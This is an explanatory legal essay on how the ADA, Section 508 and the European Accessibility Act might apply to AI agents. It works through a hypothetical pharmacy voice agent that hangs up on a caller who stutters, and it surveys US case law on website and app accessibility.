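# Disability and Accessibility Law as a Means of Regulating AI Agents

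## What are disability and accessibility laws, and why consider them for AI agents?

Disability and accessibility laws require governments, employers and businesses to give disabled people the same opportunity as everyone else to work, shop, travel and use public services. The best known is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (the ADA), a US federal civil rights law. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy, build and use accessible technology. The European Accessibility Act (the EAA) sets accessibility requirements for certain consumer products and services sold in the European Union.

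All of these laws are older than the AI agents now on sale. Congress passed the ADA when hardly any websites existed. Section 508 began in 1986 as a rule about electronic office equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The EU adopted the EAA in 2019. None of the three mentions AI agents, but they bind many of the organisations that now build agents, sell them or use them to serve customers. How far the existing duties apply to agents is a legal question, and the answer matters in practice to anyone who wants to govern agents without waiting for new legislation.

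### What AI agents do

An AI assistant is software built on a language model that converses with a user and answers requests. An AI agent also takes actions for someone, such as browsing, booking, buying or sending messages. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot helps a person draft a message, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's email, work out a reply and send it. Because companies often market agents as "assistants", it is more reliable to distinguish the two by whether the software takes actions than by its label.

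Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, is a typical consumer agent. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel, negotiate on a person's behalf, and keep working on longer tasks after the person closes the app. It can pay with a one-time card number that hides the real card details. In the announcement, Meta promises that Muse checks with the person before sending an email or making a purchase, and that it shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Two weeks after the launch, CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported that Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT.

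OpenAI's rival product, Dots, works inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, and to Europe for the first time. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

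AI agents could be more useful to some disabled people than to anyone else. Someone who cannot see a screen or hold a mouse might ask an agent to fill in a form that a badly built website prevents them from completing themselves. This only works if the person can operate the agent.

An agent usually has a developer, the company that makes it, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it to serve people. A shop that puts another company's agent on its customer service line is a deployer. Meta is both, because it makes Muse and offers it directly to the public. The laws below differ in which of the two they bind.

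### Two kinds of law

Anti-discrimination laws forbid unequal treatment. They state a general duty, and courts and regulators work out what it demands in each case. The ADA is the main American example. It protects anyone with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity such as seeing, walking or concentrating, as well as people with a history of such an impairment and people whom others perceive as having one. The Justice Department's *Introduction to the Americans with Disabilities Act* sets out whom it binds:

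- Title I binds employers with 15 or more employees.
- Title II binds state and local governments in everything they do, from schools to courts.
- Title III binds businesses and nonprofits that serve the public, such as shops, hotels, restaurants and doctors' offices.

The statute calls the businesses covered by Title III "public accommodations" and sorts them into twelve categories. Its central rule entitles disabled people to the "full and equal enjoyment" of what such a business offers (govinfo, *Prohibition of discrimination by public accommodations*). A business breaks this rule if it turns disabled customers away, gives them something inferior, or refuses a reasonable modification, which is a change to a usual policy or practice that a disabled person needs in order to be served equally. The business has a defence if it can show that the change would fundamentally alter what it offers.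 The wording doesn't depend on a particular technology, so lawyers could later apply it to websites. But because the wording is general, a business may not know exactly what it must do until someone complains.

Two other laws follow this model. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids disability discrimination by US federal agencies and by organisations that receive federal money. The Equality Act 2010 requires employers, public bodies and anyone who provides services to the public in England, Wales and Scotland to make "reasonable adjustments" for disabled people.

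Accessibility laws set requirements that a product or service must meet, whether or not a disabled person has yet tried to use it. Section 508 binds federal agencies, including the Postal Service. The Access Board, an independent federal body, writes the technical standards, and agencies must include them in their purchasing rules. The law places no direct duty on developers, but it affects them through the market because agencies are supposed to prefer software that meets the standards.

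The EAA binds private companies directly. Johnson, Browne and Harris (2025) explain in *European Accessibility Act Goes Live* that it covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and service providers that offer certain products and services in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act applies only to the products and services it lists, including computers and smartphones with their operating systems, ticket machines, cash machines, consumer banking, e-books, messaging services and e-commerce. Because the EAA is a directive, each member state had to write it into national law and now enforces it with its own penalties. Those national laws have applied since 28 June 2025.

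The distinction between the two kinds of law is useful but not exact. In 2024 the Justice Department issued a rule under Title II of the ADA that requires the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet a specific technical standard, so one part of an anti-discrimination law now works much like an accessibility law. The EAA excuses a company that can show that complying would be a disproportionate burden, which requires a case-by-case judgement.

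### The standards, and the tools they serve

Accessibility standards are easiest to understand alongside assistive technology, the tools that help disabled people operate other technology. These include switches, which let a person control a computer with a single movement, and speech devices, which talk for people who cannot. Another is the screen reader, which relies on a page's code to turn what is on the screen into speech or braille. A sighted customer can see that a grey button does not work yet, but a screen reader can announce "Buy, button, unavailable" only if the code includes the button's name, type and current state.

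The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) tell designers how to supply that information, among other things. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, publishes them as testable criteria under four principles: content must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each criterion is graded A (the most basic), AA or AAA. At level A, a page's functions must work from a keyboard. At level AA, ordinary text must have a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, and level AAA raises that to 7 to 1. The current version is WCAG 2.2, and most companies aim for AA. In American law, Section 508 is still based on WCAG 2.0, from 2008.

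EN 301 549 is the European technical standard for accessible information technology. It applies WCAG to web pages, documents and software, and adds requirements for hardware, support services and other areas WCAG doesn't cover. Johnson and colleagues note that it generally tracks the Section 508 standards, with some differences. A supplier that meets one set of standards therefore already meets much of the other.

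Buyers rarely test all this themselves. They ask the supplier for a conformance report, a statement of how far a product meets a standard, often on a form called a VPAT (Voluntary Product Accessibility Template). The supplier usually fills in the form, stating whether the product supports each criterion fully, partly or not at all, so the report's reliability depends on how well the product was tested.

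All these standards are designed with human users in mind. *Affora* (2026), a paper on designing interfaces that AI agents can use, observes that WCAG and related standards give an interface a structure beneath its styling, mainly to help people, including those who use assistive technology. AI agents also use this structure. Several research systems navigate pages using the "accessibility tree", the same outline of names, types and states that screen readers rely on.

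### Interface requirements and behavioural requirements

Interface requirements govern how people perceive and operate a system, while behavioural requirements govern what the system says, decides or does. Suppose a shopping agent finds a kettle, puts it in a basket and shows the customer a prompt with the price and an "Approve" button.

An interface requirement for this agent might be that a screen reader can announce the price and the button, and that the customer can press the button from a keyboard. A behavioural requirement might be that the agent does not pay until the customer approves.

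An agent can follow either rule while breaking the other. It could show a properly labelled prompt but charge the card before the customer answers. Or it could wait for approval but display the price as an unlabelled image, so that a blind customer either gives up or approves the charge without knowing the amount. The interface rule also applies only to controls that exist, so a developer could remove the approval step and have less to make accessible.

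The technical standards behind Section 508 and the EAA consist largely of interface requirements. The ADA is harder to classify because its duties concern an organisation's policies and practices, which can closely resemble behaviour. For example, a shop's customer service agent might end a chat after two minutes of silence. A customer who types with a switch may need longer and could ask for more time as a reasonable modification, which would change the agent's behaviour. But WCAG also has a criterion on time limits, so the same problem could be treated as an interface fault. Cases near the border between interface and behaviour matter most for AI agents, since a conversation is both the agent's interface and a large part of its behaviour.

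### The case for looking here, and the doubt

These laws are attractive because they are already in force. Their coverage of software is also fairly well established, though the legal basis varies. Section 508 and the EAA cover software explicitly. The ADA's text doesn't mention websites, but the Justice Department said in 1996 that businesses must make theirs accessible, and many courts have since agreed, as Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues recount in *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*. The department has never given private businesses a detailed technical standard. Developers, litigants and courts have often used WCAG instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Public Accommodations in Web Services*.

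Some of the laws also let individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. Sommerfield and colleagues cite a count of nearly 2,500 federal lawsuits over inaccessible websites in 2024. Most such cases settle, often with a promise to fix the site. Under Title III, a private plaintiff can win a court order requiring changes but not damages, although some state laws, including those of New York and California, also allow damages. In *Orozco v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court held that individuals can sue a federal agency under Section 508, again for an order rather than money.

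That is more legal machinery than a new AI statute would start with. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites the ADA and the EAA as precedents for regulating agents through their interfaces. Still, the ADA's record is a reason for modest expectations. Decades after it became law, a 2025 survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, found barriers on 95 percent of the top million home pages. American courts also disagree on whether Title III covers a business with no physical premises, so it may not cover an agent that exists only online.

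A deeper doubt is that legislators wrote these laws to secure equal access for disabled people, not to make automated systems safe. An equality rule depends on comparing how people are treated. The Justice Department's introduction to the ADA gives the example of a recreation centre that admits only people from the surrounding zip code. If it refuses a person with epilepsy who lives elsewhere, it has not broken the ADA, because it would have refused anyone who lived outside the zip code. By the same reasoning, a shopping agent that overpays for every user's purchases, or sends every user's private emails to the wrong address, treats disabled users no worse than others, so they would need to complain under some other law.

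The reasoning changes when a fault harms disabled people more than others. If an agent shows sighted customers the price before it pays, but doesn't give blind customers the price in a form they can use, blind customers lack a protection that others have, and the accessibility failure is also a safety failure.

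## What does the Americans with Disabilities Act require of a business that uses an AI agent?

Title III of the ADA regulates how businesses treat disabled customers, whether through a cashier, a recorded message or an AI agent. Congress set out the duties in 42 U.S.C. § 12182, and the Justice Department added detail in 28 CFR part 36, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations*. The current text of the regulation is online in the eCFR.

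Suppose a pharmacy replaces its telephone staff with a voice agent that orders refills, answers questions about prescriptions and books vaccinations. The agent treats a one-second pause as the end of the caller's turn, and it hangs up after three turns it cannot interpret. A customer who stutters calls to renew a prescription and blocks on the name of the drug, and the agent hangs up on him. He calls twice more with the same result.

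### What the caller must show

Judge Hug wrote in *Arizona v. Harkins Amusement Enterprises, Inc* (2010) that a plaintiff suing under Title III must prove that they are disabled, that the defendant is a private business or organisation running, owning or leasing a public accommodation, and that it denied them its services because of their disability.

Stuttering will usually satisfy the first requirement. The regulation lists speech impairments as impairments, and speaking and communicating as major life activities. A condition that comes and goes counts if it is substantially limiting when active, and courts must disregard the benefit of techniques a person has learned to manage it. Both rules help someone whose speech is fluent on some days and not on others. The second requirement is easy here because the regulation names pharmacies in its list of covered businesses. (A pharmacy with no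 physical shop would raise the dispute about online businesses that the next section takes up.)

The pharmacy will probably contest the third, and it can argue that the agent treats everyone alike because it hangs up on anyone who pauses too long. But Title III forbids more than deliberate exclusion. It also forbids "standards or criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect, and several of its specific duties require a business to do something extra for disabled customers.

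The caller also needs a reason to ask for a court order. Sommerfield and colleagues report that businesses have won a few website cases by arguing that the barriers didn't really hinder the plaintiff, or that the plaintiff didn't plan to come back. The caller should have little trouble on either point because he has a monthly prescription.

### Screening rules and reasonable modifications

A business may not apply eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary to provide the service. The Justice Department's 1991 guidance (reproduced on the accessibility website Corada) gives the example of a shop that accepts only a driver's licence as identification. This policy excludes people whose eyesight or epilepsy prevents them from getting a licence, even though another photo ID would do.

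The pharmacy's agent arguably makes fluent speech a condition of service. The pharmacy could reply that the timeout is a technical setting that nobody chose as a way to screen customers, but a 2002 appeals court case makes that reply harder to defend. Quimbee's *Rendon v. Valleycrest Productions, Ltd*, a case brief, describes how the quiz show *Millionaire* picked contestants through an automated telephone line, on which callers answered recorded questions by pressing keys. Disabled callers sued, and the Department of Justice supported them in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellant*. The court allowed the claim to proceed, although the barrier was a telephone process and the callers had never reached the studio.

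The pharmacy has a good reason to confirm who is calling before it discusses someone's medication. The regulation permits safety requirements based on actual risks, not speculation or stereotypes. That would justify asking for a name and date of birth, but requiring the caller to give them without a pause would be much harder to justify.

A caller with a disability might want a reasonable modification, such as a longer pause before the agent responds or a transfer to a staff member. The customer normally has to request a modification, but one who cannot get past the agent has no one to ask.

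The closest precedent, *Dudley v. Hannaford Bros. Co.* (2003), involves a human cashier at a Maine supermarket. According to the trial court's findings, reproduced on the website Hall Approved, David Dudley walked with a limp and slurred his speech. The cashier thought he was drunk and refused to sell him wine coolers. He explained that he was disabled, but the employees told him that store policy did not allow them to reconsider a refusal. The trial court found the policy discriminatory, and the appeals court agreed, according to a summary on the case-law website Casemine.

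The court condemned the policy of never correcting the cashier's mistake. That matters for voice agents because speech recognition will sometimes fail, however well a developer builds it. When a pharmacy's agent misunderstands a caller, the pharmacy is in a much better legal position if the agent then transfers him to a person than if it hangs up.

For a few industries the regulation lists specific modifications, and some of them would directly govern an agent's behaviour. A hotel that takes bookings "by any means", including through a third party, must describe its accessible rooms in enough detail for disabled guests to judge whether one suits them, and must guarantee the specific room a guest reserves. Ticket sellers must offer accessible seats during the same hours and stages of sale as other seats, and may not demand proof of disability. If a hotel's booking agent confirmed an accessible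 room and then assigned an ordinary one, the hotel would be in breach even if the confirmation worked fully with a screen reader.

### Effective communication, and who pays for it

A business must provide auxiliary aids and services when a disabled person needs them for effective communication. The regulation's examples include interpreters, captions, large print, screen reader software and "accessible electronic and information technology". According to the guidance on Corada, the Department of Justice left the list open to avoid excluding devices that did not yet exist. Under the same guidance, a business need not use the most advanced technology as long as what it uses is effective.

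Nearly all the examples concern hearing or sight. A caller who stutters would rely on a more general item, the "acquisition or modification of equipment or devices", which would plausibly include changing how long the agent waits. The business should consult him but makes the final choice, as long as the solution is effective and timely and protects his privacy and independence. The pharmacy could instead offer keypad entry, text messages or a person to talk to. A callback the next morning would be a poor substitute if he needs the medicine tonight. The pharmacy also cannot require him to bring someone to speak for him.

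If a business uses an automated system to receive and direct telephone calls, the regulation also requires that system to provide "effective real-time communication" with people who use auxiliary aids, including relay services. In a relay call, an operator or an online service passes messages between the disabled person and the business, for example by converting text to speech. The business must answer relay calls as it answers any others. The Department explains in Corada's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations* that businesses must not disconnect or refuse these calls, a rule that state agencies and advocacy groups had urged it to adopt. A business also may not make the customer sign an authorisation form or waiver first, according to guidance from the National Association of the Deaf (2020).

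This is the part of the regulation that comes closest to describing a voice agent. A pharmacy would break it if its agent treated relay operators as unauthorised third parties and refused to discuss prescriptions with them. But the rule protects people who use an aid. Our caller speaks for himself, so its wording doesn't cover him and he has to rely on the general duty. It would cover him if he called through a speech-to-speech relay, in which an operator repeats what the caller says.

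The pharmacy may not charge disabled customers extra to cover the cost of any of this. The case would be harder if it charged everyone three dollars to order through a person and nothing to order through the agent. ILRU's *Public Accommodations*, a guide to the surcharge rule, cites a two-part test from *Dare v. California* (1999). A court asks whether the fee pays for something the law requires for equal treatment, and whether it is a charge that non-disabled people would not face. The pharmacy would argue that many non-disabled customers pay the three dollars because they dislike talking to software. The caller would reply that, unlike them, he can't avoid the fee. He seems to have the better argument, though the test does not settle the question.

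### What the pharmacy may answer

A business can raise the main defence, fundamental alteration, against both modifications and auxiliary aids, but the statute puts the burden on the business to "demonstrate" the alteration. Waiting four seconds instead of one does not alter the business of selling medicine. A transfer to staff is slightly more debatable because the pharmacy has deliberately stopped using people to answer the phone, but it still has a pharmacist behind the counter. A company that had never employed anyone to deal with customers would have a stronger argument.

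The business can also refuse to provide an auxiliary aid if it proves that doing so would be an undue burden, meaning "significant difficulty or expense". The relevant factors include the cost of the aid and the resources of the site and of any parent company, so one branch of a national chain can't rely only on its own budget. The pharmacy might argue that the developer fixed the pause length and that changing suppliers would be expensive. Even if a court accepted that argument, the pharmacy would still have to provide an alternative aid that avoided the burden, if one existed.

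The wording on eligibility criteria is less precise. The business is not liable if the criteria "can be shown to be necessary", but the statute does not specify who must show this. In practice, the business wants the exception and has the evidence.

Under section 36.306 of the regulation, businesses need not supply personal devices such as wheelchairs and hearing aids, or personal services such as help with eating and dressing. The pharmacy therefore does not have to give the caller a speech device or an AI agent of his own. Whether a business must provide a technology depends on how it is used as well as on its type. Screen reader software is on the regulation's list of auxiliary aids, so a shop might have to provide it on a self-service terminal, but a customer probably couldn't demand a copy for use at home. Similarly, explaining a prescription to a customer who can't read the label looks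 like communication about a sale, while reminding him every evening to take the tablets looks more like a personal service.

### Access and content

The law is less helpful to a disabled customer who wants a different service from the one everyone else uses. Under section 36.307, a business need not alter its inventory to include goods designed for disabled people. The usual example is a bookshop, which must admit and serve blind customers but need not stock books in Braille. However, a shop that places special orders for other customers must generally do so for disabled customers too.

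Judge Posner, in *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha Insurance Company* (1999), extended this reasoning from goods on a shelf to the terms of a contract. Two men with HIV had bought health insurance policies that limited lifetime benefits for AIDS-related conditions to $25,000 in one case and $100,000 in the other, compared with $1 million for other conditions. The insurer won even though it admitted that it could not justify the difference on actuarial grounds. Posner held that Title III does not regulate the content of goods and services, and that a policy with a lower limit is a different product. He worried that judges would otherwise have to decide how many Braille books each shop should carry. Lambda Legal's *Lambda and ALCC warn ruling undermines ADA protections* (1999), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports a vote of two to one.

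Even so, Posner wrote in the ruling that "full and equal enjoyment" includes the right to buy on equal terms as well as the right to enter the shop. A camera shop can't refuse to sell to disabled customers or charge them more, and an insurer can't refuse to cover a broken leg because the patient has AIDS.

A similar argument failed in *Harkins*. A deaf man and a man with very low vision sued an Arizona cinema chain that offered few captioned showings and no audio description, which is narration of the on-screen action. The trial court dismissed the case because captions and narration would change the content of the service. The appeals court reversed most of that decision. Judge Hug reasoned that an auxiliary aid is by definition additional and different, so the rule about content cannot cancel the duty to provide aids. Otherwise, he reasoned, a courthouse's operators could defend having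 no ramp by arguing that everyone had equal access to the steps.

The victory was partial, as the court held that the ADA did not require open captions, which the whole audience sees, because the Justice Department's commentary exempted them. The chain could also still argue that providing closed captions, which only individual viewers see, would fundamentally alter its service or impose an undue burden. The Department has since issued a regulation requiring cinemas to provide closed captions and audio description for digital films distributed with those features, though they don't have to produce captions for a film that comes without them.

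A language model's answer is hard to classify because the model composes it on the spot. Neither case involved anything similar, so the rest of this analysis is an argument from those cases, not settled law. The most useful question is whether the customer wants the same information in a usable form or different information. If a shopping agent displays a chart comparing kettles, a blind customer who asks for a description of the chart is in the same position as the plaintiffs in *Harkins*. A customer who complains that the agent provides too little information about kettles for people with weak hands is closer to the reader who wants Braille books, and will probably lose.

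Plain language is a difficult case between the two. Suppose a customer with an intellectual disability asks the pharmacy's agent to explain the dosage instructions in simpler words. The agent would have to write new sentences, which looks like new content. But a sign language interpreter also produces new sentences, and the ADA treats interpreters as an aid. The stronger objection would be that simpler wording might leave out a warning.

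An answer can also be worse because of the customer's disability. Suppose the agent usually mentions that a cheaper generic drug is available, but skips this when a call runs long. Callers who stutter would hear about the cheaper drug less often and pay more. Like the camera shop, the pharmacy would be selling on unequal terms, and a court could conclude this without judging the agent's answers in general. If the agent never mentioned generics to anyone, a caller who stutters would have no claim under this reasoning, even if the advice was bad.

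### What a court could order

If the caller wins, the court can order the pharmacy to change its practice. In *Dudley*, according to Casemine, the supermarket had to stop enforcing its policy against reconsidering refusals and pay a $5,000 civil penalty and the plaintiff's legal fees. Title III alone does not provide for a civil penalty in a private suit.

An order against the pharmacy could require a longer pause, a way to reach staff that doesn't depend on fluent speech, or both. It would not need to specify how the model works. But the developer may update the agent after the case ends and bring the fault back. The regulation requires businesses to keep accessible features of facilities and equipment in working order, and allows only isolated or temporary interruptions for maintenance or repairs. A plaintiff could argue that this covers an accessibility setting that disappears in an update,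 although the drafters plainly had lifts and ramps in mind.

### Deployer and developer

The pharmacy, as the deployer, is responsible for its agent even if another company built it. The statute forbids a business to discriminate against its customers "directly, or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". Buying a technical fix for a website has given businesses little protection. According to Sommerfield and colleagues, about a quarter of the digital accessibility lawsuits filed in 2024 were against companies that used "overlays", add-on tools that are supposed to make a site accessible.

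The pharmacy can still try to recover its costs from the developer. The regulation lets a landlord and a tenant divide their ADA responsibilities by contract, and the pharmacy and the developer could make a similar agreement. Their agreement would bind only the two of them, so the caller could still sue the pharmacy.

Suing the developer is harder. Title III applies to anyone who "owns, leases (or leases to), or operates" a place of public accommodation. A company that licenses a voice agent to a pharmacy doesn't own or lease the pharmacy. Federal regulations define a facility to include equipment, so a plaintiff might argue that a developer who leases out the telephone system leases part of the place. But by the same logic, any firm that rents out cash registers could be sued, so a court would probably hesitate to accept this argument.

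"Operates" is a more promising basis for a claim against the developer if the developer controls the service. If it hosts the agent, answers every call, decides when to hang up and gives the pharmacy no way to change the settings, it effectively runs the pharmacy's telephone service. A developer that sells a configurable tool and lets the pharmacy set the pause length has a much better defence.

A plaintiff suing a developer could also cite the statute's ban on discriminatory methods of administration, which applies to any "individual or entity". But the ban may add nothing to the plaintiff's case, because it appears in a subsection that explains the general rule about owners, lessors and operators, and the Justice Department's version of the ban applies only to a "public accommodation".

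If a company instead offers its agent directly to the public, as Meta does with Muse, its obligations depend on whether the service is itself a public accommodation. The Act's twelve categories of public accommodation include a "travel service", which seems to cover an agent that books trips, but some courts would also ask whether the service has physical premises.

Employment law gives plaintiffs a more direct way to sue suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin held that a rejected job applicant had adequately alleged that a supplier of hiring software was an "employer" under the ADA. That argument depends on Title I's definition of an employer, so a customer suing under Title III would still have to show that the developer operates the business it supplies.

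## How have American courts applied the Act to websites, apps and other software?

American courts mostly agree that Title III of the ADA covers a website or app that people use to buy from a physical shop or restaurant, but they disagree about businesses that operate only online. The disagreement matters for AI because many companies offer assistants and agents entirely through software, with no premises customers can visit.

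### Software linked to a physical business

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's in 2016 after trying at least twice to order a customised pizza from a nearby store. His screen reader could not read the company's website or app. Domino's argued that the ADA did not cover its online ordering.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, disagreed. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), Judge Owens reasoned that the Act applies to the services "of" a public accommodation, wherever the customer is, and not only to services provided "in" one. He took the distinction from *National Federation of the Blind v. Target Corp.* (2006), in which a federal trial court in California let blind customers sue over Target's website to the extent that its faults kept them from using what the stores offered.

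Domino's customers used the site and app to find a restaurant and order food from it. Owens wrote that this link, or "nexus", between the software and the restaurants was critical to his analysis. He left open whether the Act covers a shop's website if the site's faults don't impede access to what the physical shop sells. For example, a supermarket's site may have a page of recipe videos that a blind visitor can't use, but the visitor may still be able to buy the groceries.

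After Robles sued, Domino's added a telephone number for customers who use screen readers. Owens held that the company could not win without a trial just by offering the number, because nobody had yet gathered evidence on how well the line worked. The Supreme Court declined to review his decision in *Domino's Pizza, LLC v. Robles* (2019), which left the ruling in force without endorsing it.

For a few months in 2021, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, took a much narrower view. The case, *Gil v. Winn-Dixie*, concerned a supermarket chain's website, where customers could refill prescriptions, find stores and get coupons, according to BCLP's *Website Accessibility Alert* (2021). The trial judge found the site "heavily integrated" with the stores and ordered the company to make it accessible. Winn-Dixie told the court this would cost at least $250,000, as Goodwin's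 *Because Of Winn-Dixie, Companies Threatened With Website-Accessibility Litigation Can Raise Stronger Defenses* (2021) reports.

A divided appeals panel reversed that decision, holding that a website is not itself a place of public accommodation and that the site's connection to the stores did not bring it under the Act. The law firm Troutman notes that the panel distinguished the Domino's case partly because Winn-Dixie sold nothing through its site, but also rejected the nexus test. Later that year the Eleventh Circuit vacated the panel's decision because the trial judge's order had expired, so it is no longer binding.

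Florida's trial courts have since been more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Herrera v. Beach Jads Corp.*, a 2026 case against a clothing shop, the judge described an inaccessible website as an "intangible barrier" to the goods in a company's physical stores. Nakata (2026) notes in *August 2026 Accessibility Legal Update* that the Eleventh Circuit still hasn't explained how strong the link between site and store must be.

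### Businesses that exist only online

Tammy Frost, a blind knitter, used to buy Lion Brand yarn from shops such as Joann Fabrics. She alleged that when she tried Lion Brand's own website, her screen reader did not announce a pop-up offering 15 percent off or a price drop from $5.99 to $4.19, and that the colour swatches lacked adequate descriptions. The company asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that a website is not a "place".

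Judge Menendez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in *Frost v. Lion Brand Yarn Company* in February 2025. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, had not decided the question, so she had to choose between two lines of cases.

The cases that favoured Frost began in 1994 with *Carparts*, in which the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, considered a health plan that paid far less for AIDS-related illness than for other conditions. The court observed that the statute lists a "travel service" as a public accommodation, and that many travel services deal with customers by phone or post. It thought it would be "irrational" to protect someone who buys a service in an office but not someone who buys it by phone. Posner adopted this view in *Doe*, the insurance case discussed earlier, and included a website among the facilities that must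 admit disabled people. That remark was not necessary to the result, since the insurer won.

Trial courts later applied the same reasoning to companies on the internet. In *National Association of the Deaf v. Netflix* (2012), where deaf viewers wanted captions on streamed films, a Massachusetts judge held that a streaming service could count as a service establishment, a place of entertainment or a rental establishment. He relied on lawmakers' expectation, in a congressional report, that accommodations would "keep pace" with technology. According to Level Access' *Web Accessibility Lawsuits*, a federal court in Vermont in 2015 allowed a claim against Scribd, an e-book subscription service whose website and apps did not work properly with screen readers. The court suggested that Congress wrote "place" because it lacked a less cumbersome word for businesses that serve the public.

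Courts that take the opposing view rely on the statute's examples of public accommodations. The Congressional Research Service cites *Winegard v. Newsday* (2021), in which a New York trial judge counted at least 49 physical places among 50 examples. The judge also asked why Congress would have written "office of an accountant" if it meant any accounting business. The Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits had already held that a public accommodation must be a physical place. A California judge followed the Ninth Circuit's rule and dismissed a similar claim against Netflix in the same year that the Massachusetts judge allowed one.

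The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has applied the physical-place rule to more than web pages. In *Peoples v. Discover* (2010), a blind cardholder complained that the company had failed to consider his blindness when it refused to refund charges he called fraudulent. He was challenging how the company made a decision, but he lost because its service was not a physical place. In August 2026 a Pennsylvania judge dismissed a claim against GoDaddy, which registers and hosts websites, for the same reason. The customer had dealt with GoDaddy only online, and Nakata reports that the judge did not let him amend his complaint because no amendment could supply a physical place.

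California's state courts take the same position. In *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022), a visually impaired customer sued a cleaning-products company that had no shops, arguing that its website was a public accommodation. He relied on the ADA to support a claim under the Unruh Act, California's civil rights law. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case, according to Troutman's *California Appeals Court Determines ADA Not Applicable to E-Commerce Websites* (2022).

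Most federal trial judges in New York hold that the Act covers online-only businesses, but Chief Judge Laura Swain of the Southern District of New York recently ruled that it does not. Her main argument, as summarised in BCLP's *SDNY Chief Judge Holds That Stand Alone Website Is Not a Place*, was that Congress did not address television shopping channels or mail-order companies, though both existed when it passed the Act. She therefore would not infer that Congress meant to include a newer kind of business without premises.

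Swain and the *Carparts* court both start from the fact that people in 1990 already bought things without visiting a shop, but they draw opposite conclusions. The statute's wording seems to favour Swain slightly, although "travel service" fits her reading poorly. The statute's purpose favours *Carparts*, because a rule limited to physical premises protects disabled people less as more businesses move online.

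In *Frost v. Lion Brand Yarn Company*, Judge Menendez found reasonable arguments on both sides of whether a public accommodation needs a physical structure. She noted that the main appeals court rulings on this question came from disputes that were not about website access, and that most concerned insurance benefits. In her view, the rulings against coverage would have reached the same result without a physical-structure rule, since their real point was that Title III does not control the terms of an insurance policy. She decided only that the Frosts could proceed, and the case was still pending in April 2025 (Yi, 2025).

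The split affects where people sue. California had four federal website cases in 2025, while New York had 1,021. Launey and Vu, lawyers who track ADA litigation, attribute California's small number largely to the split.

### Liability without a technical standard

Domino's also argued that holding it liable would be unfair when nobody had told it what an accessible website required. The Justice Department had announced in 2010 that it was considering rules for business websites, but it withdrew the proposal in 2017. The trial judge agreed with Domino's and dismissed the case.

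On appeal, Owens answered the objection by separating the duty from the remedy. The duty came from the Act, which requires full and equal enjoyment, and from the regulation on effective communication. Domino's had known since at least 1996, when the Department announced its position, that both applied to its online services. Robles was suing over an alleged breach of that duty, not over a failure to follow WCAG. If he proved his case, the court could order Domino's to meet WCAG 2.0 as a remedy.

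In June 2021 the trial court found that Robles had been unable to order a pizza from the Domino's website and required the company to bring the site up to WCAG 2.0. It also awarded him $4,000 under the Unruh Act, according to the Southeast ADA Center's *Robles v. Domino's Pizza LLC*. The court did not decide the claim about the app because the two sides disputed whether the app was accessible. It therefore considered the website and the app separately, but this doesn't settle whether a company with an accessible website may offer an inaccessible app.

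WCAG had already entered American law through settlements and court orders. By 2019 the Justice Department had required WCAG 2.0 at level AA in many settlements and consent decrees, which are agreements that a court approves and can enforce. The trial judge in *Winn-Dixie* had ordered the supermarket to follow WCAG too. In *2026 Crystal Ball*, Vu (2026) predicts no new Title III regulations for businesses soon, partly because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to repeal ten regulations for each one they add.

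The same reasoning would make it hard for a company to argue that it can't be liable for an AI agent until accessibility rules for agents exist. A court could find that a voice agent failed to communicate effectively with a caller who stutters, even though no regulation specifies how long an agent must wait for an answer. Writing an order about an agent's conduct would be harder than writing one about a web page, for which the judge can borrow WCAG's testable criteria. Without such a list, the judge might have to set the terms case by case, with help from expert witnesses.

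### Vending machines and kiosks

Cases on self-service machines help show when a customer can sue the machine's supplier. In *Magee v. Coca-Cola*, a blind man sued over drinks machines he couldn't use in a hospital and a bus station. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a vending machine is not a place of public accommodation. It acknowledged that the hospital and the bus station were covered and might have duties concerning the machines, but Magee had sued only Coca-Cola.

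The Justice Department agreed with the result in a 2017 brief to the Supreme Court. According to the Federalist Society's *Website Inaccessibility*, the Department added that the Act's application to websites and digital services might "someday" deserve the Court's attention, but that this case was not suitable.

Check-in kiosks raise less doubt about coverage because the business that uses the kiosk usually also runs the premises. In *Labcorp v. Davis*, blind patients sued a laboratory company because they could not independently use the touch-screen kiosks in its patient centres. They did not need to prove that a kiosk was a "place", since they were suing the company that ran the centres. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a class action could include people who had suffered no injury, but it dismissed the case in 2025 without answering that question.

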